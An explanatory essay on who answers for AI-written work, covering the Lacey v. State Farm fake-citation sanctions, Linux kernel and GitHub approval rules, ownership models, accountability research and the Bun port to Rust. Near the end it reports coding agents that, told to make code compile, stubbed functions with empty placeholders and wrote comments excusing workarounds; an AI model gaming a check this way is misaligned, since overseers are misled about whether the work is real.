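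Amazon's denial of a new approval rule may also be narrower than it sounds. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of press coverage, some of the failures occurred where teams either had no rule requiring two people to authorise a code change or bypassed it. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If that rule covered all changes, Amazon could have made approval stricter without adding a special requirement for engineers who use AI, and both the denial and the reports would be accurate.

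### Fake citations between two law firms

Much more came out in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in Los Angeles. In April 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers, from the two firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief seeking documents that the insurer was withholding as privileged. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes, found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases it cited. He was unable to find one of the cases, and a long quotation attributed to another did not appear in that decision.

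About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain under oath what had happened. Their declarations, attached to his sanctions order (C.D. Cal. 2025), together give a fairly complete account of who did what.

| Question | Answer from the order and declarations |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the brief? | Wilner requested it from both sides, and a K&L Gates associate offered to write the plaintiff's draft |
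| Who wrote it? | An Ellis George partner prepared an outline using AI tools, and the associate turned it into a brief and added research of his own |
| Who checked it? | The associate checked the cases he had found himself, but nobody checked those from the outline |
| Who approved it? | The Ellis George partner, whose firm agreed to finalise and file it and whose signature it carried |
| Who took the blame? | Both firms, jointly |

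The partner had sent his outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked. He was preparing for a trial due to begin on the day of the filing. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and believed that the citations came "already cite checked". A K&L Gates partner gave general comments and presumed, without confirming it, that the final stage would include a proper check. The Ellis George partner assumed that somebody had done the check.

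Three lawyers therefore relied on a check that never took place. Their trust was reasonable, since they had worked together for years and thought highly of one another. But it depended on the partner having prepared the outline as he usually did. Only he knew that he had used AI for the research, and that his reputation was therefore no longer good evidence that the citations were real.

The lawyers also missed a chance to correct the problem. On the day of the filing, Wilner emailed them about two citations he couldn't verify. They replaced both and filed a new version roughly two hours later, but it still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had already found. In effect, they treated the judge's partial check as a full one. Wilner thought resubmitting the brief without disclosing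 the use of AI was perhaps the worst part of their conduct.

The three lawyers had the time and skill to check the citations, and any of them could have found the errors before the filing if he had thought it was his job. Wilner issued his order to explain on 15 April, and by 18 April each of them had gone through every citation. In Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum, by contrast, approvers can't understand what they approve.

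When Wilner announced that he was considering sanctions, the firms apologised together but defended themselves separately. K&L Gates argued that its lawyers had not used AI, had no reason to doubt their trusted colleagues, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Ellis George argued that its partner was not mainly responsible for drafting and had assumed that the main drafters would check the citations. If both defences had succeeded, neither the firm that drafted the brief nor the firm that signed it would have been sanctioned.

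Ellis George also stressed that its partner had used AI tools designed for lawyers. His declaration lists two of these, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, but also Google's Gemini, which was not designed for lawyers.

Wilner accepted neither defence and concluded that the lawyers had collectively acted in a manner "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out the briefs and refused the plaintiff's request for the documents, although she had done nothing wrong. He also made the firms pay the insurer $31,100, jointly and severally, so the insurer could collect the full amount from either firm and the court did not have to decide how much each had contributed. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because he found their admissions full and sincere.

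### Why one record was better than the others

According to public accounts of Amazon's outages, an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice in one incident, and somebody had misconfigured permissions in another. Neither account identifies the people who asked for, checked or approved the work. Amazon has a long-standing internal process for reviewing errors, so its managers may well know who they are. If so, the engineers may be fully accountable to Amazon even though the public can't see it.

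Wilner got better answers mainly because he could demand them. He asked which lawyers and staff were responsible and whether anyone had used AI, gave them three days to answer under oath, and could punish them for their conduct. In Bovens's terms, he was a forum with power over the people who had to explain themselves. The lawyers' emails also helped because they showed when the outline and drafts had passed between the firms.

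He also had a clearer standard to apply than most investigators of a software failure. Under federal rules, a lawyer who presents a filing to a court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal claims. The signature did not make anyone check the citations, and it was no better evidence of a check than a GitHub approval, but everyone knew what it was supposed to mean. A software company would have to define for itself what its reviewers certify when they approve a change.

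Even this record has gaps. The Ellis George partner could not tell whether one of his tools had invented the citations or he had made a copying mistake, although Wilner attributed the errors to AI. Wilner wrote that K&L Gates had resubmitted the brief, but that firm's partner declared that his colleague at Ellis George had filed the final version. The lawyers also had an incentive to describe what happened as an honest misunderstanding, though Wilner saw no reason to doubt them.

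Wilner chose to hold the two firms jointly responsible, and no individual faced a penalty. These gaps don't explain why, since he knew which partner had used AI without telling anyone, which associate had left the outline's citations unchecked, and who had signed the brief.

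## Which division of roles makes one person answerable?

The two law firms in *Lacey* had never agreed which of them would check the citations, so each could argue afterwards that it had been the other's job. A team can prevent that argument by deciding who will answer for a change before anyone asks an AI system to write it. There are five main ways to do this, and organisations often combine them:

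| Who answers | What that person must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The requester, as if she had written everything herself | The whole change | She doesn't read it and leaves the checking to reviewers |
| One named owner for each change, who need not be the requester | What the change is for, what could go wrong and how to maintain it | The owner has no time to check and no power to refuse |
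| A reviewer independent of the requester, as well as the requester | Enough to judge the change without relying on the requester's account | Each relies on the other, or both lack the same knowledge |
| A standing owner for each part of the code | That part, and what depends on it | A fault arises between two parts, or the owner has too much to review |
| One owner for a whole system or batch of changes | How people and agents produced and checked the work | The owner is too far from the work to notice a fault |

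### The requester as full author

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel and decide what to accept. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that she has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Maintainers add their own lines when they pass the patch on, so the history names the contributor and each maintainer who passed it on.

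The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all its AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant may find a bug, write a fix and test it, but it must never send anything itself.

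The certificate covers only where code came from, not whether it works. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* fills that gap by telling contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. A maintainer may ask a contributor to explain the code, demand extra testing, or reject the patch outright. If the contributor can't defend the code, the maintainer doesn't have to review it in detail. The requester therefore has to answer to someone who can question her and refuse her work, which is roughly what Bovens means by accountability.

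According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel maintainers who met in late 2025 quickly agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable. They also agreed that contributors should disclose their tools, but disclosure turned out to be much harder to settle.

### Labelling the tool

The rules that came with Linux 7.0 called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. Some developers complained that this gave AI companies free advertising. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed a shorter version that said only "LLM". He also said that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches.

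Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the label altogether because people used it unevenly and nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, objected on the kernel's mailing list. He wanted to know when a contributor had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly, but he didn't care which model it was.

By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes to the upcoming version had the label, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others left the label off deliberately.

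A label that most people omit can mislead a reviewer. Suppose 40% of the changes had really involved AI. A third of the unlabeled changes would then be partly AI-written, and a maintainer who read them less carefully because they had no label would often be making a mistake. The people who add the label may also be more conscientious, so the extra scrutiny may go to the patches that need it least.

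The Linux kernel documentation still included a request for the short label in September, but the request was gone by early November. Contributors are still supposed to describe which tools they used, what they asked for, which parts the tools produced and how they tested the result. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, quotes a report from a meeting of kernel developers who wanted this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and saw no need for it in the changelog. The post objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused serious defects when they appear.

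That is a loss for anyone studying AI-written code, although the label already gave them a poor sample. It matters much less for accountability, because the Signed-off-by line still names a person who must explain the patch. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued similarly in the October discussion that developers should understand what they are doing whatever tools they use. He sarcastically suggested banning compilers too, so that everyone would have to write assembly code.

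### Other projects' rules, including a ban

Most open-source projects have no written policy on AI contributions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 AI policies for contributors. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% explicitly discouraged them. About half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a human to be involved. So only about 9% of the 1,000 projects had a written requirement for human involvement, even though most developers seem to agree that a human must answer for the code.

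QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, uses the same certificate of origin as Linux, but in 2025 its developers came to the opposite conclusion and decided to decline any contribution they believed contained AI-generated code. They reasoned that nobody could honestly certify the origin of such code while its copyright status was unsettled.

A ban also simplifies accountability if everyone obeys it, since whoever submitted the code wrote it. But the kernel's experience suggests that a project can't count on contributors to disclose AI use even when it is allowed. A ban gives anyone who uses AI anyway a strong reason to hide it. The reviewer then isn't told about the tool or the prompts, and a contributor who pretends to have written the code can hardly say honestly how well she checked it.

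### "You submitted it, you own it"

Developers had adopted much the same norm before the kernel's maintainers wrote theirs down. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. Many developers endorsed the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code". One described a workplace rule that whoever opens a pull request always owns it and may never shift responsibility to AI.

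This rule is clear and takes almost no effort to apply. Anyone can look up who submitted a change, and nobody has to work out who wrote which line. Under this rule, the engineer at the lens company could not have used the excuse that the agent missed the billing program.

But the same discussions are full of complaints about people who submit code they haven't read. One reviewer felt like the first person to look at it. Another asked the submitters whether they knew what their code did, found that they didn't, and refused to approve it. A team with six reviewers was getting 30 pull requests a day, or five per reviewer. If each request took an hour to review properly, the reviewers would have little time for anything else.

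Baltes and colleagues found these posts by searching for "ai slop", a term for low-quality AI output, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. They do show that people can endorse the norm while their colleagues ignore it. The researchers compare the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource, in this case reviewers' attention. The requester saves time by using the agent, but somebody else has to read the output.

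This can happen even when everybody accepts the rule. Suppose that reading a change properly takes an hour, one change in twenty has a serious fault, and reading catches 70% of those faults. An engineer who reads everything then spends about 29 hours for each fault she catches. If being blamed for a fault would be less trouble to her than 29 hours of reading, she is better off not reading. If she expects a colleague to catch 70% of the faults she leaves in, that threshold rises to about 95 hours.

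Real engineers also care about their pride, their colleagues and their customers, but the example shows that the rule works only if engineers face consequences both for owning a fault and for handing a careless change to a reviewer. The kernel's maintainers can impose the second consequence by rejecting a patch without reading it closely. Developers in the posts suggested other measures, including a limit of 500 lines per pull request, a rule that authors review their own changes first, and live walkthroughs in which the author has to explain the code.

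The rule can also put the blame on someone who has very little control. Baltes and colleagues found developers whose employers had imposed AI tools on them without giving them a meaningful choice. If the lens company told its engineers to use agents for everything and expected each of them to merge ten changes a day, an engineer who couldn't refuse the tool or take longer over the work would still be answerable for every fault that the target made likely. The rule would officially put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

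Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody has to submit a change. A person who doesn't understand what the agent wrote can ask it for something smaller, find someone who does understand it, or hold the change back. They can argue that these options give her all the control she needs, and that any softer rule would excuse everyone who didn't bother to read the change.

This is a good reply for Linux, where holding a patch back usually means, at worst, that the kernel does without it for a while. It works inside a company only if engineers can hold changes back without being punished. Where they can't, the rule makes them responsible for a decision that somebody else made. The rule's defenders could accept this and keep the rule, because two people can both be fully responsible. The engineer would answer for submitting code she hadn't read, and her manager would answer for a target that left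 no time to read it. But under "you submitted it, you own it", only the engineer's name appears on the record.

### One named owner for each change

The requester may also be the wrong person to own a change. A product manager can now ask an agent for a new feature without being able to judge or maintain the code. If a company sets an agent to start work whenever an error report arrives, there may be no requester in the ordinary sense. In these cases, the company can name an owner for each change, who accepts it before review and looks after it once it is running.

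Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers about the extra conditions they set before reviewing an AI-written pull request. Some 42% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32% wanted an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." More reviewers wanted passing tests (67%) or a clear description of the change's purpose (57%). Only 19% said they used the same criteria whoever had written the change.

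So an owner's name matters to many reviewers, but it does not replace evidence. Reviewers also favored evidence when judging newcomers. Over 80% said they were strongly influenced by how professionally a newcomer responded to feedback and by evidence of proper testing. Only 21% gave the same weight to a stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer. Promises take little effort, and an AI system can write them too. A sensible answer to a question about the code is harder to fake, although a contributor could still paste the question into a chatbot.

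The value of a person who can vouch for the code is clearest with refactorings, which are supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents were likely to accept a refactoring from a person without further explanation, but only 20% were likely to accept one from an AI. Tests can't prove that the behaviour is unchanged, so the reviewer relies partly on the author's word. Rahman and colleagues warn that the real gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

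Respondents also suggested rules for their own teams. In a third of the 171 usable answers, they asked for evidence suited to the type of change. A database change, for example, might need a trial run and a plan for reversing it. Others wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person could have open at once, which would address the workload problem that Baltes and colleagues describe.

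Rahman and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI use is too weak on its own, and the kernel's trouble with its label supports this conclusion. They propose a "stewardship trace", a record of what the AI generated, what people revised, how they tested the result, which assumptions are still open and who will maintain it. The entry for open assumptions might have helped the lens company most. An owner who had to fill it in could have written that nobody had checked billing, or might have noticed the omission while considering what to list.

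She could also have left it blank, or asked the agent to fill it in. Naming an owner can become a formality, just as approval can, especially if one engineer owns forty changes a week. The survey shows what reviewers say they want, but it doesn't measure whether changes with a named owner have fewer faults.

### A reviewer who didn't ask for the change

If a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of a pull request by Copilot, its coding agent, towards the required number, so somebody else must approve it (*Review output from Copilot*). In an earlier version from 2025, the requester couldn't approve such a pull request at all.

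In effect, GitHub treats the requester as the author. Agarwal and colleagues considered this one of two defensible definitions, but it is the safer one for this purpose. If the requester's approval counted, she could request a change, approve it and merge it without anyone else having to know about it. But the rule depends on GitHub being able to identify the requester. If another company's agent opens a pull request under its own account, the person who gave it the task may look like any other reviewer.

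In September 2026, GitHub made it possible to satisfy an approval rule without a second person. Administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and adding new code cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that the AI reviewer would give full reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's coding agent.

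The September announcement makes no exception for those pull requests. If the product makes none either, a company that requires one approval could find that the engineer's approval of the agent's work doesn't count, because she asked for the work, but an approval from the same supplier's AI reviewer does. The code could improve, since the AI reviewer might well find more faults than a colleague in a hurry. But the company would no longer have a second person to ask about the change, and might not notice until it needed one.

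At the lens company, the colleague who approved the change had not requested it, but this independence alone wasn't enough. A company should probably choose reviewers who have relevant knowledge and did not request the change themselves.

When two people are involved, it can also be unclear which of them answers for what. One solution is to make the requester answerable for whether the change does what the product manager needed, and the reviewer for whether it could harm anything else. Each would then have a reason to check, because neither could claim to have thought the other had done it.

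### Standing owners of parts of the code

Many organisations give each part of the code a permanent owner who must approve any change to it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Linux maintainers have this role, and the kernel's instructions for AI assistants include running a script that looks up the maintainers of the affected code. A GitHub project can keep a file that assigns parts of the code to people or teams, and can require an owner's approval before a merge. When Sadowski and colleagues described Google's review process in 2018, every directory had owners, and one of them had to approve each change to it. Anthropic still uses named owners for the most critical parts of its coding product.

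Standing owners know the code and remain after the requester has moved to another job. They can also compensate when the requester knows very little. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 15% of the proposed team rules would send risky AI-written changes to a suitable person. For example, anything involving permissions would go to the owner of the login system.

But the lens company's change never touched the billing team's files, so a rule based on files would not have alerted the team. The company would have needed an owner for the customer record itself, someone who knew which programs relied on it and whom to warn. Software teams tend to assign owners to programs because programs are easy to list. As a result, no one may be responsible for a fault in how two programs interact.

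When the owner is a team, responsibility can also diffuse among its members. If GitHub's file lists several owners for some code, approval from any one of them is enough. Each member of a six-person billing team could leave a request for someone else, or approve it quickly, assuming that whoever knew the code best would object. A rota can fix this with little effort, because everyone then knows whose turn it is.

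The volume of changes is harder to manage. Coding agents let anyone propose changes to code they have never seen, and all those changes go to the same few owners. An owner who can't keep up may start approving changes without reading them. A company can give her authority to limit how many she accepts, as kernel maintainers can by giving heavily generated patches lower priority. This helps her keep reading carefully, but it slows down everyone else, so managers may be tempted to take the authority away.

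### One owner for the whole

Scientific journals have dealt with a similar problem for longer than software companies have. A medical paper may have a dozen authors, and the statistician may not know how the doctors collected the samples. If the results are wrong, each author can say the mistake was in somebody else's part.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, includes accountability in its definition of an author. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to make sure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated. The committee says that journals should not list AI systems as authors because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. A chatbot that wrote every paragraph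 would still fail the last condition. The human authors must disclose how they used it and answer for what it wrote.

This separates contributing to the work from answering for it, as does the kernel's policy, which allows AI to write a patch but not to sign it. The journals' definition is also more practical than "full responsibility", because it specifies what an author must do when somebody finds a mistake. The lens company's engineer could have promised to find out what went wrong with any change she submitted, even if she could not have guaranteed that her changes were free of problems.

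Some journals go further and ask for one or more guarantors, authors who take responsibility for the integrity of the whole paper. A guarantor can't repeat every analysis, so she needs to know who did each part, have good reason to trust them, and be able to get the data if someone raises a doubt. If she meets these conditions, she can answer for work she understands only in outline.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest, as one option, giving a batch of agents' changes an owner, which could work the same way. The owner would decide which agents may work on the system, which tests they must pass and which changes a person has to read. She would answer for those decisions even if she had never opened most of the code. If the billing fault had happened under this arrangement, she would have had to explain why no test ran the monthly charges with a paused customer.

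The danger is that the owner is simply the most senior person available. A head of department who signs as guarantor for work she hasn't followed may be easy to identify but unable to explain it. Her co-authors may also become less careful because she has taken on the responsibility.

Engineering has a stricter rule. In the United States, a licensed engineer may generally seal plans only if she prepared them or if others did so under her direct control and personal supervision. She may not seal work she had no control over, even if she is willing to take the blame for it. A software company could likewise name someone as the owner of a system only if she can change how its agents work and switch them off. But it would be difficult for the owner to claim direct supervision of thousands of changes, so the company would have to decide how much control is enough.

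An owner can also be responsible for one question across the whole product. Ververs and colleagues note that in Scrum, a common method of organising software teams, only the product owner decides which requirements the software must meet. That person doesn't need to read code. At the lens company, a product owner would have had to decide whether a paused customer pays. The product manager thought the answer too obvious to write down, and no technical reviewer had been asked to decide it. One written sentence about it would have given the agent something to test.

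### Which arrangements have evidence behind them?

An independent reviewer has the best experimental support. In Cymek's X-ray experiments, pairs found many more targets than individuals did. However, the participants were not software engineers, and the second inspectors had not been asked to vouch for anything. The evidence for standing owners comes from real software, but it is mostly correlations between ownership and defects, which may partly reflect how many people worked on the code.

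The case for the other three rests mainly on reasoning. It is plausible that a requester reads more carefully if she counts as the author, that a named owner looks after a change, and that a guarantor asks her colleagues harder questions. Surveys and online discussions show that many developers believe in the first two, but these sources don't compare outcomes in teams with and without such rules.

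There is a little evidence about written policies as a whole. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use, richer review discussions and some differences in code quality. That is encouraging, but well-run projects may be more likely to write a policy. A typical policy also combines several rules, so a difference in quality could come from the duty to disclose, the duty to involve a human, or somebody paying attention to the problem.

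Stricter rules may disadvantage newcomers, who have no track record. Afroz and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, as projects came under pressure from AI-generated contributions and began to defend themselves. Some of the rejected work was probably poor, but a one-time contributor may later become a maintainer, and a project that relies on standing owners needs a way to replace them. Most of the reviewers in the survey seemed to recognise this. When a pull request looked like unmodified AI output and they suspected that the newcomer would not stay, only 13% said they would close it, while 56% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it.

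## Does requiring a sign-off make people check?

Asking a newcomer to explain a pull request shows whether she has thought about it, which a click on an approval button can't show. But most ways of making one person responsible end with such a click or a signature, and it isn't clear that either makes anyone read more carefully.

### Having to justify a judgement

Psychologists have mostly studied this by telling some participants that they will have to explain their judgements. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They tended to give too much weight to what they read first, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Learning this afterwards did not remove the bias. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes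 similar experiments in which accountability made people's thinking more complex and self-critical.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, because once they have made up their minds, they tend to defend their decision instead of reconsidering it. The audience they answer to should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should also care more about how people reached their judgement than about what they decided. People shouldn't know the audience's view, because the easiest course would then be to agree with it.

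*Do the Right Thing* found something similar among professionals from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. It also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were right. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability virtually always influences decisions, but that its influence is "not always good".

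Lerner and Tetlock favored judging people on how they decide (process accountability) over judging them on results (outcome accountability), but that may not work better everywhere. In a later forecasting tournament, people held accountable for accurate predictions did better than those held accountable for good reasoning. But forecasters get more frequent feedback than reviewers do. If one change in twenty has a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything unread will look fine 95% of the time, so a company that judges reviewers only by results will learn very slowly which of them read the changes.

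The lens company's approval rule met some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The colleague knew in advance that his name would be on the record, and his employer had the right to question him. But nobody would ask how he had checked the change unless it failed, and he knew that the engineer wanted him to approve it.

### People who supervise a machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a target centred while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the other instruments never did.

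The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who used it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it.

Knowing that the aid was fallible did not keep participants checking it. They even underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A reminder that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little to make reviewers check.

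Accountability seems to work better. Wilkins, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people supervising automation made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A company that mainly tracks how quickly its reviewers respond may be making them accountable for the wrong thing.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not when they were held accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people rely less on an unreliable aid.

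The results were weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested commercial pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that holding them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps most pilots already feel accountable to their passengers, and a researcher's questions add little. Or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case the feeling may not have made them check.

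Software engineers are probably more like the pilots than the students. Many of the engineers Alami and colleagues interviewed already felt accountable because of pride or reputation, and a required signature may not add much. It could matter more for someone who sees the code as the agent's work and the review as a formality.

Reviewers also usually work without anyone watching them. Wilkins tested whether accountability persists in this situation by having 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures: the number of resources players shared, the player's score, and the partner's score. But they did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so the experiment is weak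 evidence that expecting an interview made people feel accountable.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have required second checks for decades. In many children's wards, two nurses must check a medicine before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

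The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5% of them, so the hospital's records could have looked very good. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, as a nurse would by asking "five millilitres, agreed?"

Where the rules required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. The study also observed too few independent checks to show that they are useless. It does show that a hospital can get nurses to perform a second check without getting the independence that was supposed to make it valuable.

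Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. Nurses may do a better job when they have a reason to want a second opinion, or more careful nurses may ask for one more often. If nurses mostly asked about difficult doses, the true benefit could be larger.

Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses, which is a lot of nursing time for a procedure with uncertain benefits. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a record of a completed double check doesn't necessarily mean the check was independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, most of which would be familiar to a software team.

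A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found, according to IVTEAM, insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. This seems reasonable, since most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. In simulations where nurses check separately, pairs find more errors than individuals, although the benefit seems limited to experienced nurses.

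In software, the value of a second approval depends mainly on what the approver receives. If the engineer sends a colleague an agent-written summary saying that the change is small and all the tests pass, the colleague starts the review expecting no problems, and the second signature may add very little.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether every scan needs both. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or one in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about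 90% of scans went to one radiologist.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other (61,248 against 109,692), or about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. Yet screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with about the same rate of false alarms.

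A better test is how many cancers screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and it succeeded. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading.

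Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers may therefore not have been worth finding.

The trial shows that screening can drop most second human readings without missing more cancers, if something else decides which scans need a second reader. The riskiest scans still had two readers, so the trial doesn't show that second readers are useless. It also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right scans from the benefit of the marks on them. Radiologists may also pay more attention to a scan when they know nobody else will read it, but the trial did not test this.

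A software company could similarly send only its riskiest changes to a second reviewer. Cursor's product already uses a risk score to decide which changes need a person. But the AI in MASAI judged scans that it had not produced, and the researchers had a good way to find its mistakes, since a missed cancer often causes symptoms within two years. A company may never learn which of its unread changes had faults. Its risk score could also miss the same faults as its reviewers. The lens company's change might well have looked low-risk because it touched no billing code.

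### How much could one engineer read?

Even a conscientious reviewer can read only a limited amount. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. At its fastest, the AI system Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

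Suppose a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour carefully. The table shows how long one person would need:

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much code as the original contained | 535,496 | 1,339 | 167 |
| Everything that the change added | 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 315 |
| The original and the new code side by side | 1,544,768 | 3,862 | 483 |

In eleven eight-hour days, this reviewer would read 35,200 lines, or about 3.5% of what the change added. Comparing all of the old and new code in that time would take 44 people. Even a reviewer who read 2,000 lines an hour would need 63 days for the new code alone. This is an extreme case of the problem Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which agents produce far more than a person can verify.

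Sumner therefore relied on other kinds of checking. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two AI reviewers checked each change. They saw the changed lines but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

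The main evidence came from Bun's existing tests, which could run unaltered on the new version because they are written in a different language. On one of the six platforms, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the change after all the tests had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were skipped. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

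When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders. They also started writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Someone who checked only whether the code compiled would have thought the agents were doing well.

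The new version introduced 19 known regressions, or faults that the old one didn't have, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. One regression came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The Zig version always carried out an instruction inside that line, but the finished Rust product left it out. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed this. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had left in place and marked as temporary in a comment. A careful reader would probably have questioned it.

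Sumner pressed the merge button and later explained publicly how he had decided that merging was safe, so responsibility for the port is fairly clear, even though he could not have read all of it. But this case is unusually easy because a single engineer was working on a program he had created. If three people had supervised the agents, each might have thought another was watching the AI reviewers.

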